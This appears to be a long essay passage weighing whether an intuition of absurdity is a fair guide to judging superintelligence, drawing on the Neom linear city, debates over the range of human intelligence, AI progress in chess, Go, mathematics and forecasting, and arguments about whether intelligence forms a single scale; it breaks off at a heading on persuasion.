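The dismissal of The Line as absurd has held up so far. Saudi Arabia announced the project in 2021 as the centrepiece of Neom, a new region on the Red Sea coast. It was to be a car-free city for nine million people, housed in two mirrored skyscrapers 500 metres high, 170 kilometres long and together 200 metres wide. Scott Alexander called the project insane and utterly impossible in *Neom Neom Neom* in August 2022.

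Alexander later said that his main argument against the linear city had been its absurdity, but his post also gives other reasons. Building a city in a line puts its inhabitants as far apart as possible. The promotional video advertised a 20-minute journey from end to end, which requires a train travelling at about 500 kilometres an hour without stopping. If nobody is to walk more than a kilometre or so, the train needs about 85 stops. Even one minute lost at each would make the journey longer than an hour and a half. Express trains would help a little, but Alexander saw no way to make up for the distances the shape creates.

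The economist Robin Hanson knew these objections and defended the design anyway. In *Why The Line* he agreed that travel would be easier if the builders packed the same buildings into a circle 6.6 kilometres across. But he argued that people dislike very dense megastructures because they lose sun and views and feel controlled. A long thin building gives far more residents a view of the desert, so he thought it might be the densest city that people would choose to live in. He did not predict success. He listed transport, light, dust, earthquakes, governance and money among the things that could go wrong, and mentioned a prediction market that gave the project more than a 50% chance of abandonment by 2028. Still, he found a reason for the design that someone who dismissed it as "absurd" would miss.

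By 2026 the Saudis had greatly scaled back The Line. *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) reported that Neom had put off further work until after 2030 at the earliest and was redesigning the towers to make them cheaper. Neom's executives once imagined 1.5 million residents by 2030, then 300,000, and now aim for at most 100,000. The money is going to a port and to infrastructure that might attract data centres. The Straits Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venues* cites an October Reuters report that Saudi Arabia had also shelved a 46,000-seat World Cup stadium inside The Line. *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) reports that Neom's website now describes a phased expansion that follows demand.

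The project still officially exists. The head of the sovereign wealth fund that owns Neom insisted in April that no project there had been cancelled, only postponed, and said The Line was "good to have, but it's not a must have", according to Khaleej Times' *Some Neom projects have been delayed, not cancelled, says Saudi PIF chief* (2026). Forecasters could therefore dispute for years whether a prediction of "abandonment" was correct.

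Alexander's predictions were clearer, because he ended his post with probabilities. He gave a 5% chance that by 2030 Neom would have an impressive ski resort where an ordinary rich person could book a room. Martin reports that the resort will get no new investment until after 2030, so that estimate looks safe. He also gave a 75% chance that at least 50,000 people would live in whatever Neom had become by 2030. If fewer do, he will have been too optimistic about Neom and will score −1.386 on that question, twice as bad as a coin flip.

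His boldest forecast was that Saudi Arabia had less than a 1% chance of building anything at least 100 metres wide, 100 metres high and a kilometre long before 2040. Such a block would have 1/1,700 of the volume of The Line. Even at ten times the cost per cubic metre implied by a trillion-dollar budget for The Line, it would cost about $6 billion, which the kingdom could afford if its ruler wanted the block. Nothing since 2022 contradicts the forecast, but it seems too confident. While one is thinking about a 170-kilometre city, building even one kilometre of it seems ridiculous too, so it is easy to slide from ruling out the city to ruling out the kilometre.

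Alexander's reasons also only partly explain the retreat. Martin mentions doubts about feasibility, but also budget deficits, disappointing foreign investment and then the war with Iran. If oil prices had been higher and the region more peaceful, the builders might have got further before the trains became a problem.

Even so, Alexander was in a much better position to judge The Line than Rutherford was to judge atomic energy. People have built cities and railways long enough to know roughly what they cost. The Saudis also named the design, the budget and the date, so he only had to doubt that one plan would succeed on schedule. Rutherford's claim had no time limit, and it covered physics that nobody had yet discovered. A sense of absurdity seems more trustworthy when it is about a definite plan in a familiar field than about whether any method will ever be found.

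### Where to stop asking

A reader complained that Alexander had simply laughed at Neom, even though Alexander believed in things that many people find absurd, including the multiverse and the danger from AI. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that all reasoning has to stop at some judgement of absurdity, and he tried to work out where it should stop.

Alexander thinks a writer should stop arguing at the first point where the audience agrees that the alternative is absurd. Nobody he knew of expected Neom to work, not even the reader who complained, so he could stop at once. With an audience of believers, he would have had to begin with the cost calculation. Writers go wrong when they claim to settle a live dispute but only laugh at one side. When Alexander was young, a friend recommended a book of pseudoscientific studies in favour of extrasensory perception. The rebuttals he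 looked up only made fun of the book, which didn't help him because he wanted to know what was wrong with the studies. By this standard, a sceptic who only laughs at AI catastrophe in front of people who take it seriously has not given them a reason to change their minds.

Alexander worries that even harmless mockery can create an echo chamber. His readers might doubt Neom for the obvious reasons, see that he doubts it too, and count his opinion as further evidence even though he has the same reasons they do.

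It is harder to know when to stop questioning assumptions when thinking alone. Nobody could finish questioning all of them, but a person who questions none is a bigot. Alexander agrees with Yudkowsky's three circumstances but finds them of limited help, since they mostly apply when someone else has already supplied clear facts that contradict the feeling of absurdity. They don't help a person decide whether to look for such facts.

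Besides keeping score of one's own predictions, Alexander suggests listening when a trusted person asks for a second look. He had called it cowardly to rely on other people's rationality in this way, but he admits that anyone who can do it is ahead of nearly everyone else. Szilard did something like it when he took Placzek's objection seriously. Alexander would also like people to occasionally pick something they are sure of and check it thoroughly. If enough people did so, one of them would sometimes find a claim that everybody had wrongly dismissed, and could tell the others.

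Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why a claim has come up. Someone who wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 can dismiss the idea. The possibility that The Line would work deserved more attention, because a government was prepared to spend $500 billion on it. Anyone who calls the plan absurd should therefore be able to explain why the government believes in it. Alexander's explanation is that the country's ruler is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him.

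Alexander is uneasy about this remedy because it explains why people might hold a false belief without showing that the belief is false. C. S. Lewis called this "Bulverism", and Alexander says he hates it. The debunking argument similarly explains why a sceptic might find an idea absurd without showing that the sceptic is wrong. For The Line, Alexander could at least check his explanation against the trains and the budget.

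## Where human minds sit on a scale of intelligence

Pessimists often explain the debunking argument's premise about intelligence with a diagram. Yudkowsky (2008) used it in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He described it at more length in *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), a blog post about a graph he liked to draw in lectures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky first draws a short horizontal line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Intelligence looks like this in everyday life because people deal only with other people. He then draws a longer line that continues far past Einstein. The mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left end, with the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point.

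Yudkowsky puts the idiot next to Einstein on the scale of intelligence because they have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few small genetic advantages, but any two people differ far less in brain design than a person and a chimpanzee do. Bostrom made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that on a less parochial view, a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth).

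If this is right, someone who has spent a lifetime among people has seen very little of the scale. They may think they know how much minds can vary because they have met quick and slow ones, just as the Indian prince might have thought he knew water because he had seen it warm and cool. A mind as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse would seem absurd to them, whether or not engineers could build one.

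Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky would have put a planet-sized computer there. He had read about such computers in science fiction at the age of twelve, and he admits that it is a fallacy to generalise from fiction. So the long stretch to the right of Einstein needs some other support, and Yudkowsky offers a little. He compares Einstein's physics to the fastest car ever built out of Jello, because he says evolution fitted the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

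The diagram combines two claims, that the human range is narrow and that the best humans are nowhere near the limit. Either could be true without the other. Nearly every adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so in that game the human range is narrow and the best players are at the limit. People differ a lot in how fast they can run a mile, so the human range there is wide, even though the fastest runners are much slower than a motorbike.

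The width of the human range affects how fast AI will overtake people. Suppose AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. Someone who spaces minds evenly along the line might expect AI to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky's spacing is right, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. People would then have very little time to react, so pessimists have good reason to care about the width of the range. But the debunking argument doesn't depend on that width. If minds far beyond the best humans are possible, experience of people is a poor guide to them, whether the human range takes up a hundredth of the line or a third.

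### What a shared brain design can show

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, thinks the argument from similar brains is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars. They all look much the same, but some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An amateur building his own car notices this and concludes that once his car can do two miles an hour, it will soon be very fast too.

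The amateur's mistake is to think that building the slow cars is nearly as easy as beating them. A slow car in the yard may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because almost all the design work for a fast car is already done. The amateur might need two centuries to catch up, because his car contains none of that work. Similarly, the cleverest people may just have better-made copies of the same brain design as everyone else. So an engineer whose AI matches a person with a damaged copy still doesn't have that design.

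Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI reached the level of a dead person long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

Grace suggests that people differ so much in intelligence because each generation adds new harmful mutations to the human genome, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of these mutations affect the brain, there will always be a spread of ability, however hard or easy it would be to improve on the design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. For example, one wrong character can stop a long computer program from running, but the small difference between the working and broken versions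 doesn't show how long the program took to write.

The similarity of human brains therefore does not show that the range of human intelligence is narrow. AI Impacts argues that the range is wide, at least compared with the range below it. In one year's Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. In a 1957 study, William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive. Running speed also varies widely among people whose bodies have nearly the same design, and the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

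These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the width of a range depends partly on the test. The Putnam spreads out the strongest students but gives many others zero, while nearly all the same students would get full marks on a spelling test for eight-year-olds. Neither result shows how far apart the students are on a scale that also includes mice. AI Impacts accepts that there is no good measure of intelligence across species, and it explicitly sets aside the question of how far above human level intelligence could extend. Its objections are therefore relevant to how fast AI might overtake people, but have little bearing on the part of the diagram that the debunking argument uses.

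### How long machines took in games

A more direct test is how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of a champion. If that range is narrow, they should have crossed it quickly.

Chess has the best records. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. A player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

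with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points therefore means an expected score of about 91%. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the record that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The first complete chess program appeared in 1957 and may have played at about 800, though that figure comes from a graph without a stated source. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove a higher rating. A program called Rybka did reach 2902 in 2006, above anything a human has achieved before or since. The crossing had taken 49 years.

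Other tasks took less time, and one took very little.

| Task | Stretch of the human range | Years AI took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner to best human | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

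The StarCraft figure is from AI Impacts (2020). The last row is from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of images sorted into categories. Programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person on it, then only three more to match a person who had practised the categories.

How quickly machines seem to have crossed the range of human skill at Go depends on where one starts counting. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015 no program had publicly beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, made by Google's DeepMind, beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A newspaper reader who first heard of computer Go in 2015 would have seen machines pass the whole professional range in six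 months. But Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs had been better than human beginners since at least 1987, and they had been improving all that time. Gradual progress can seem sudden because people are more likely to notice a program that threatens champions than one that has just become a decent club player.

On the whole, the record of games is evidence against the narrow range, because machines took half a century to cross what Yudkowsky drew as a tiny gap. However, the tasks are not a fair sample. One commenter on Alexander's post about these figures pointed out that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance. They don't hold them for adding up columns of figures, for example. If machines went from hopeless to unbeatable at a task within a month, there would be little time to hold a contest,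 and the task would be easy to leave off the list. AI Impacts itself warns that most of its examples are board games.

The same records are much better evidence on whether human champions are near the limit. Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year. They passed the human record that year, and progress did not slow down. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. If the ratings are comparable, a player with Carlsen's record rating could expect to score about 2% against the 2020 program, or two draws in 50 games. The ratings are only roughly comparable, since top programs now mostly play each other, but nobody doubts that the program would win.

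In Go, programs pulled ahead of humans even faster. In May 2017, a DeepMind program defeated Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October, DeepMind had a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points, gained in five months. At the rate chess programs improved, the same gain would have taken roughly eight years. The best human players, despite thousands of years of shared experience, were a poor guide to how well Go can be played.

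### If the human range is wide

Grace's figures changed Scott Alexander's mind. He had found Yudkowsky's diagram very convincing, and had used the story of Go to illustrate it in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. In 2017 he wrote *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* on Slate Star Codex to try to explain why machines had taken so long to get from mediocre to brilliant. He wasn't satisfied with mutations as the answer, because while they may explain why people differ, it still seemed to him that a mouse is much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein.

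Alexander considered that human brains might be bad at chess because they use their computing power inefficiently when they play it. In his analogy, a girl has a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second despite the computer's power. A bad chess player may similarly be using a brain built for swinging through trees to imitate a chess computer, very slowly, while a grandmaster has somehow put more of the underlying hardware to work. If so, machines would take a long time to cross the human range in chess, but not in tasks the brain does naturally, such as seeing and steering. Alexander thought self-driving cars counted against this, because they had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers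 and the best.

Perhaps the cars were average drivers only when all their abilities were taken together. They had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they coped worse with ice or animals in the road. Alexander accepted that this happens, but he still found it odd that such different strengths and weaknesses so often add up to performance within the human range.

His remaining explanation was that the diagram is wrong and humans are spread widely along the scale. On a hypothetical "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far above the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and continued at the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's.

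These numbers are invented, and Alexander looked for real ones. The nearest he found was the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human when measured as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but smaller when measured as a difference (2 units against 5). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use, and the quotients don't determine which is right. Anyone who claims that one gap in intelligence is wider than another first has to define what counts as equal steps.

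Alexander saw both good and bad news in a wide human range. The good news is that AI would need years to cross it in fields such as scientific planning or politics. The bad news comes from how quickly, by evolutionary standards, evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein. If that was an enormous distance, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. A wide range therefore supports the view that AI will overtake people slowly, but makes it harder to argue that evolution happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. Alexander admitted that chess engines and self-driving cars had not followed this pattern, and that his whole explanation might be wrong.

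### Mathematics since 2025

Mathematics is a good subject for extending the comparison beyond games because its problems range from school exercises to ones nobody has solved, and a computer can check the answers.

In spring 2025 a team that included the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system, on 67 problems in several areas of research. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 problems, equalled them on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the right area might have got any one of the results with some months of work. That July, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Most forecasters surveyed in 2022 had expected an AI to take years longer to do this.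 Aristotle wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step is spelled out so that a computer can check it, and the organisation behind Lean lists the result on its timeline.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat well-known problem. In September another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Only one of the seven had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math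 breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once.

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the seven. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function whose zeros, the inputs for which it equals zero, help to describe how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on one straight line. In the summer of 2026 someone at Anthropic told an unreleased version of its model Claude to make a serious attempt at a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had failed, but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

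Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independently written proof checkers. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules had compiled without an error.

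Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had speculated in October that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* mentions forecasts of 2035. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see a proof of even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that an OpenAI model had proved on 6 October. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

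AI went from the olympiad gold to solving the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. Gifted teenagers solve olympiad problems in an afternoon, while the best mathematicians had failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. If this stretch of the human range is as wide as it looks, AI crossed it very fast. It is harder to date when AI entered the lower end of the range. Programs were proving simple theorems in logic in the 1950s, so the climb could be said to have taken 70 years. But language models were still getting primary-school word problems wrong in the early 2020s, and counting from then gives about five years. Progress in mathematics therefore resembles progress in Go, which was slow at first and then very quick through the levels that people admire. Mathematics supports the narrow-range claim more than chess does, though mostly for the upper part of the range.

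The Riemann proof is a less clean comparison than a chess match because a human and an AI worked on it together. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he kept up for part of the way. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, calls Alpöge unusually adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page manuscript, which uses no AI, may offer a human proof for comparison, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says Masullo himself describes it as far from ready.

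The proof shows that the best mathematicians of the last 167 years were not at the limit of what can be proved with the ideas and tools of 2026, but not that machines can do mathematics that humans never could. Before November, a person who knew only the history of human attempts could not have told whether a solution was three months or three hundred years away.

People disagree about how far this carries over to other abilities. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

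### Whether there is one scale at all

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ordering minds on a single line like Yudkowsky's. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others. For example, an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't plan a wedding would be to the right of Einstein on Yudkowsky's line for the proof and to the left of most people for the wedding. Ranking all minds would require dividing goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of doing this is arbitrary.

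Whether an AI or a person scores higher overall can depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose an AI scores 10 for proofs, 5 for understanding cluttered scenes and 5 for planning events, while a person scores 2, 9 and 8. The AI's total is higher, 20 to 19. If scenes count double, because people spend so much of their lives looking at things, the person's total is higher, 28 to 25. Neither weighting is a mistake, and with thousands of tasks there are far more to choose from. Human abilities are not a neutral standard for choosing, since people are also hopeless at sensing electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

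Ranking intelligence on a single line may work tolerably well within our species, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow. People who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others, so a single number such as an IQ carries some information about their other abilities. This correlation holds among people, who share a brain design, but there is no reason to expect it in a system with a different design. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody concludes from this alone that they can do everything an above-average person can.

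Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the result "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities and includes occasional blunders that hardly any person would make. One of their examples is the image classifier, a program that labels what a picture shows. Classifiers can identify objects under a huge range of conditions, but researchers have found ways to make them mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that it looks the same to a person. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that these mistakes are systematic, because classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Chatbots are similarly uneven. They have learned from vast amounts of text, yet they have struggled with tasks as basic as counting.

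Because minds don't all fit on a single scale of intelligence, a silly mistake doesn't show that a machine understands nothing or is nowhere near human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes, like an image program taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, to optical illusions. People see two equal lines as unequal even after measuring them, which must look ridiculous to any creature that isn't fooled, but nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, one impressive success doesn't establish a machine's overall level. People assume a single scale when they dismiss superintelligence because a chatbot miscounted the chairs in a photograph, or when they conclude from the Riemann proof that Claude is more intelligent than Einstein.

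If intelligence can't be placed on a single line, Yudkowsky's diagram can't be literally right, and neither can the evenly spaced one he was criticizing. But the claim that machines could become superintelligent doesn't depend on such a line. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Superintelligence means exceeding the best humans at *nearly* all cognitive tasks, so a superintelligent system might not rank higher if all the weight went to the few exceptions, but it would under most sensible weightings.

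Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better than machines at some things as long as the two are built differently, so they doubt that a system is likely to surpass people at everything. Their reason doesn't depend on the idea seeming absurd. Their argument is less reassuring about catastrophe, because a system that could break into any computer network would still be dangerous even if it sometimes miscounted chairs. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

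Their view also somewhat changes the premise about intelligence. People who have dealt only with other humans have seen a limited range of abilities and only one pattern of them. In that pattern, anyone who can prove a deep theorem can also count chairs, and anyone who keeps failing at easy things is unlikely to be brilliant at hard ones. People who judge AI by these expectations will underestimate it after it blunders and overestimate it after it proves a theorem.

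## Whether human performance is close to the limit

If the best people are already about as good as anything could be at the tasks that matter, someone who has met only human minds could still have a fair idea of what minds can do. The best human chess players are clearly not that good, but chess players see the whole board and nothing in the game happens by chance. A person forecasting an election lacks many of the relevant facts, and luck decides part of the result, so a much cleverer forecaster might do hardly any better.

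The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

### Tools and brains

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the single scale of intelligence, but their main objection is that we should look at power instead, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to change the planet's climate. In that sense, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who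 are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

Yudkowsky also starts from the fact that human brains are all alike, and he concludes that better brains could do far more. We can't tell from history which of them is right, because human power grew while brains stayed the same. That growth shows that tools matter a great deal, but it doesn't show what a better brain would do with the same tools.

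A grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests, so chess is an awkward case for comparing AI with AI-assisted people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but attribute it to speed, and they think few real tasks need long calculations at high speed. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

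In many other areas, they think, there is a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster or persuader can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They predict the same for "the task of persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that the wording needs some care, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience.

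### How much error is unavoidable

A little arithmetic shows how noise can hide a difference in skill. Suppose a candidate really has a 60% chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the distance between the probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so that lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

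*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which is 0.24 here. The second part is the forecaster's own mistake, which adds 0.01 for someone who says 70%, giving an average of 0.25. In a field like this, a vast gain in intelligence would reduce that error by only 0.01.

But the 60% chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an analyst reads local newspapers that nobody else reads, and can therefore divide such races into two equal groups, one in which the candidate has a 90% chance and one in which he has a 30% chance. Her average score is 0.15. Much of what looked like luck was missing information, and a system that reads everything might find more of that information. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian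 election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files for one contest.

People have also misjudged this limit before. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Anyone who had studied only ordinary forecasters might have attributed their errors at 300 days to bad luck alone.

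### Forecasting contests in 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in Astral Codex Ten. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

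A Cup has fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so its winner needs luck as well as skill. The Cup also ranks entrants individually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. Metaculus runs a closer test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons.

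| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Did the Pros win by more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These are logarithmic scores multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a deficit of 20 points means roughly that when the bots gave the actual outcome 50%, the Pros gave it 61%. By summer 2026 that difference had almost vanished. The Pros were still ahead by 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

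So AI has caught up with a team of trained humans but not overtaken it, and the prediction still holds as stated. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists forecasting and persuasion among the essay's "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified" predictions, but for forecasting only "soon-to-be falsified" could be right at present. The questions also cover much more than geopolitics. Two typical questions in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. An average over all the questions could hide a clear lead for either AI or the humans on elections.

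Individual humans did better than the team result suggests. Nine Pros scored higher than every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer, although luck affects individual rankings more than team scores.

### What a tie can and cannot tell

A tie between the bots and the Pros in summer 2026 does not show whether the Pros are close to the limit of forecasting. If they are, bots should stop improving once they reach the Pros' level, but bots that improve quickly would also match the Pros at some point before passing them if the limit were much higher. The bots gained about 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026 and only one more by the summer. That last change is far too small to distinguish from luck, so the apparent slowdown may not mean that the bots are reaching a limit.

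Later rounds could show which explanation is right. If the bots gain another 20 points, the change will be detectable in a single season. A one-point lead would take much longer to establish. Metaculus's spring analysis had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way on 99 questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 such seasons. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027. If the two teams are still level a year or two after that, while the models behind the bots keep improving at other tasks, that will be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's limit.

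Even a lasting tie between human forecasters and bots would not show that unaided human judgement was near the limit, because top human forecasters already use AI to find information. People and bots could stay level while both kept improving. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably count that as support for their view that humans absorb whatever their tools can do.

In the spring Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same instructions but different language models, so newer models can be compared with older ones. The bot using OpenAI's o3 averaged 8.5 points against the others, and the one using the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. The similar scores could be a sign of a plateau, but the bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3, and the margins of error overlap so much that the order could be due to chance.

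ForecastBench provides better evidence for a ceiling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably matched superforecasters on this benchmark too. Some of the benchmark's questions come with a current market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. If the best humans and the best machines both fail to improve on a market, there may not be much left to know. But markets can be wrong in ways that nobody has yet learned to exploit. The company FutureSearch lets its AI bet when its forecasts differ from prices on the prediction market Kalshi, and its $100,000 grew by 6% between June and September, though a gain of that size over one summer doesn't prove much either.

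De Neufville thinks AI forecasters are well below their ceiling because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to read certain web pages that any person can read. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, is less favourable to the AI forecasters. In its work for clients, the company has not found language models equal to its human forecasters, though it admits the sample is small. It also points out that contest questions are all short-term. Nobody can yet score the bots' predictions about 2040, which are closer to the kind of forecast on which a superhuman planner would need an advantage.

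### Persuasion at 294 words a reply

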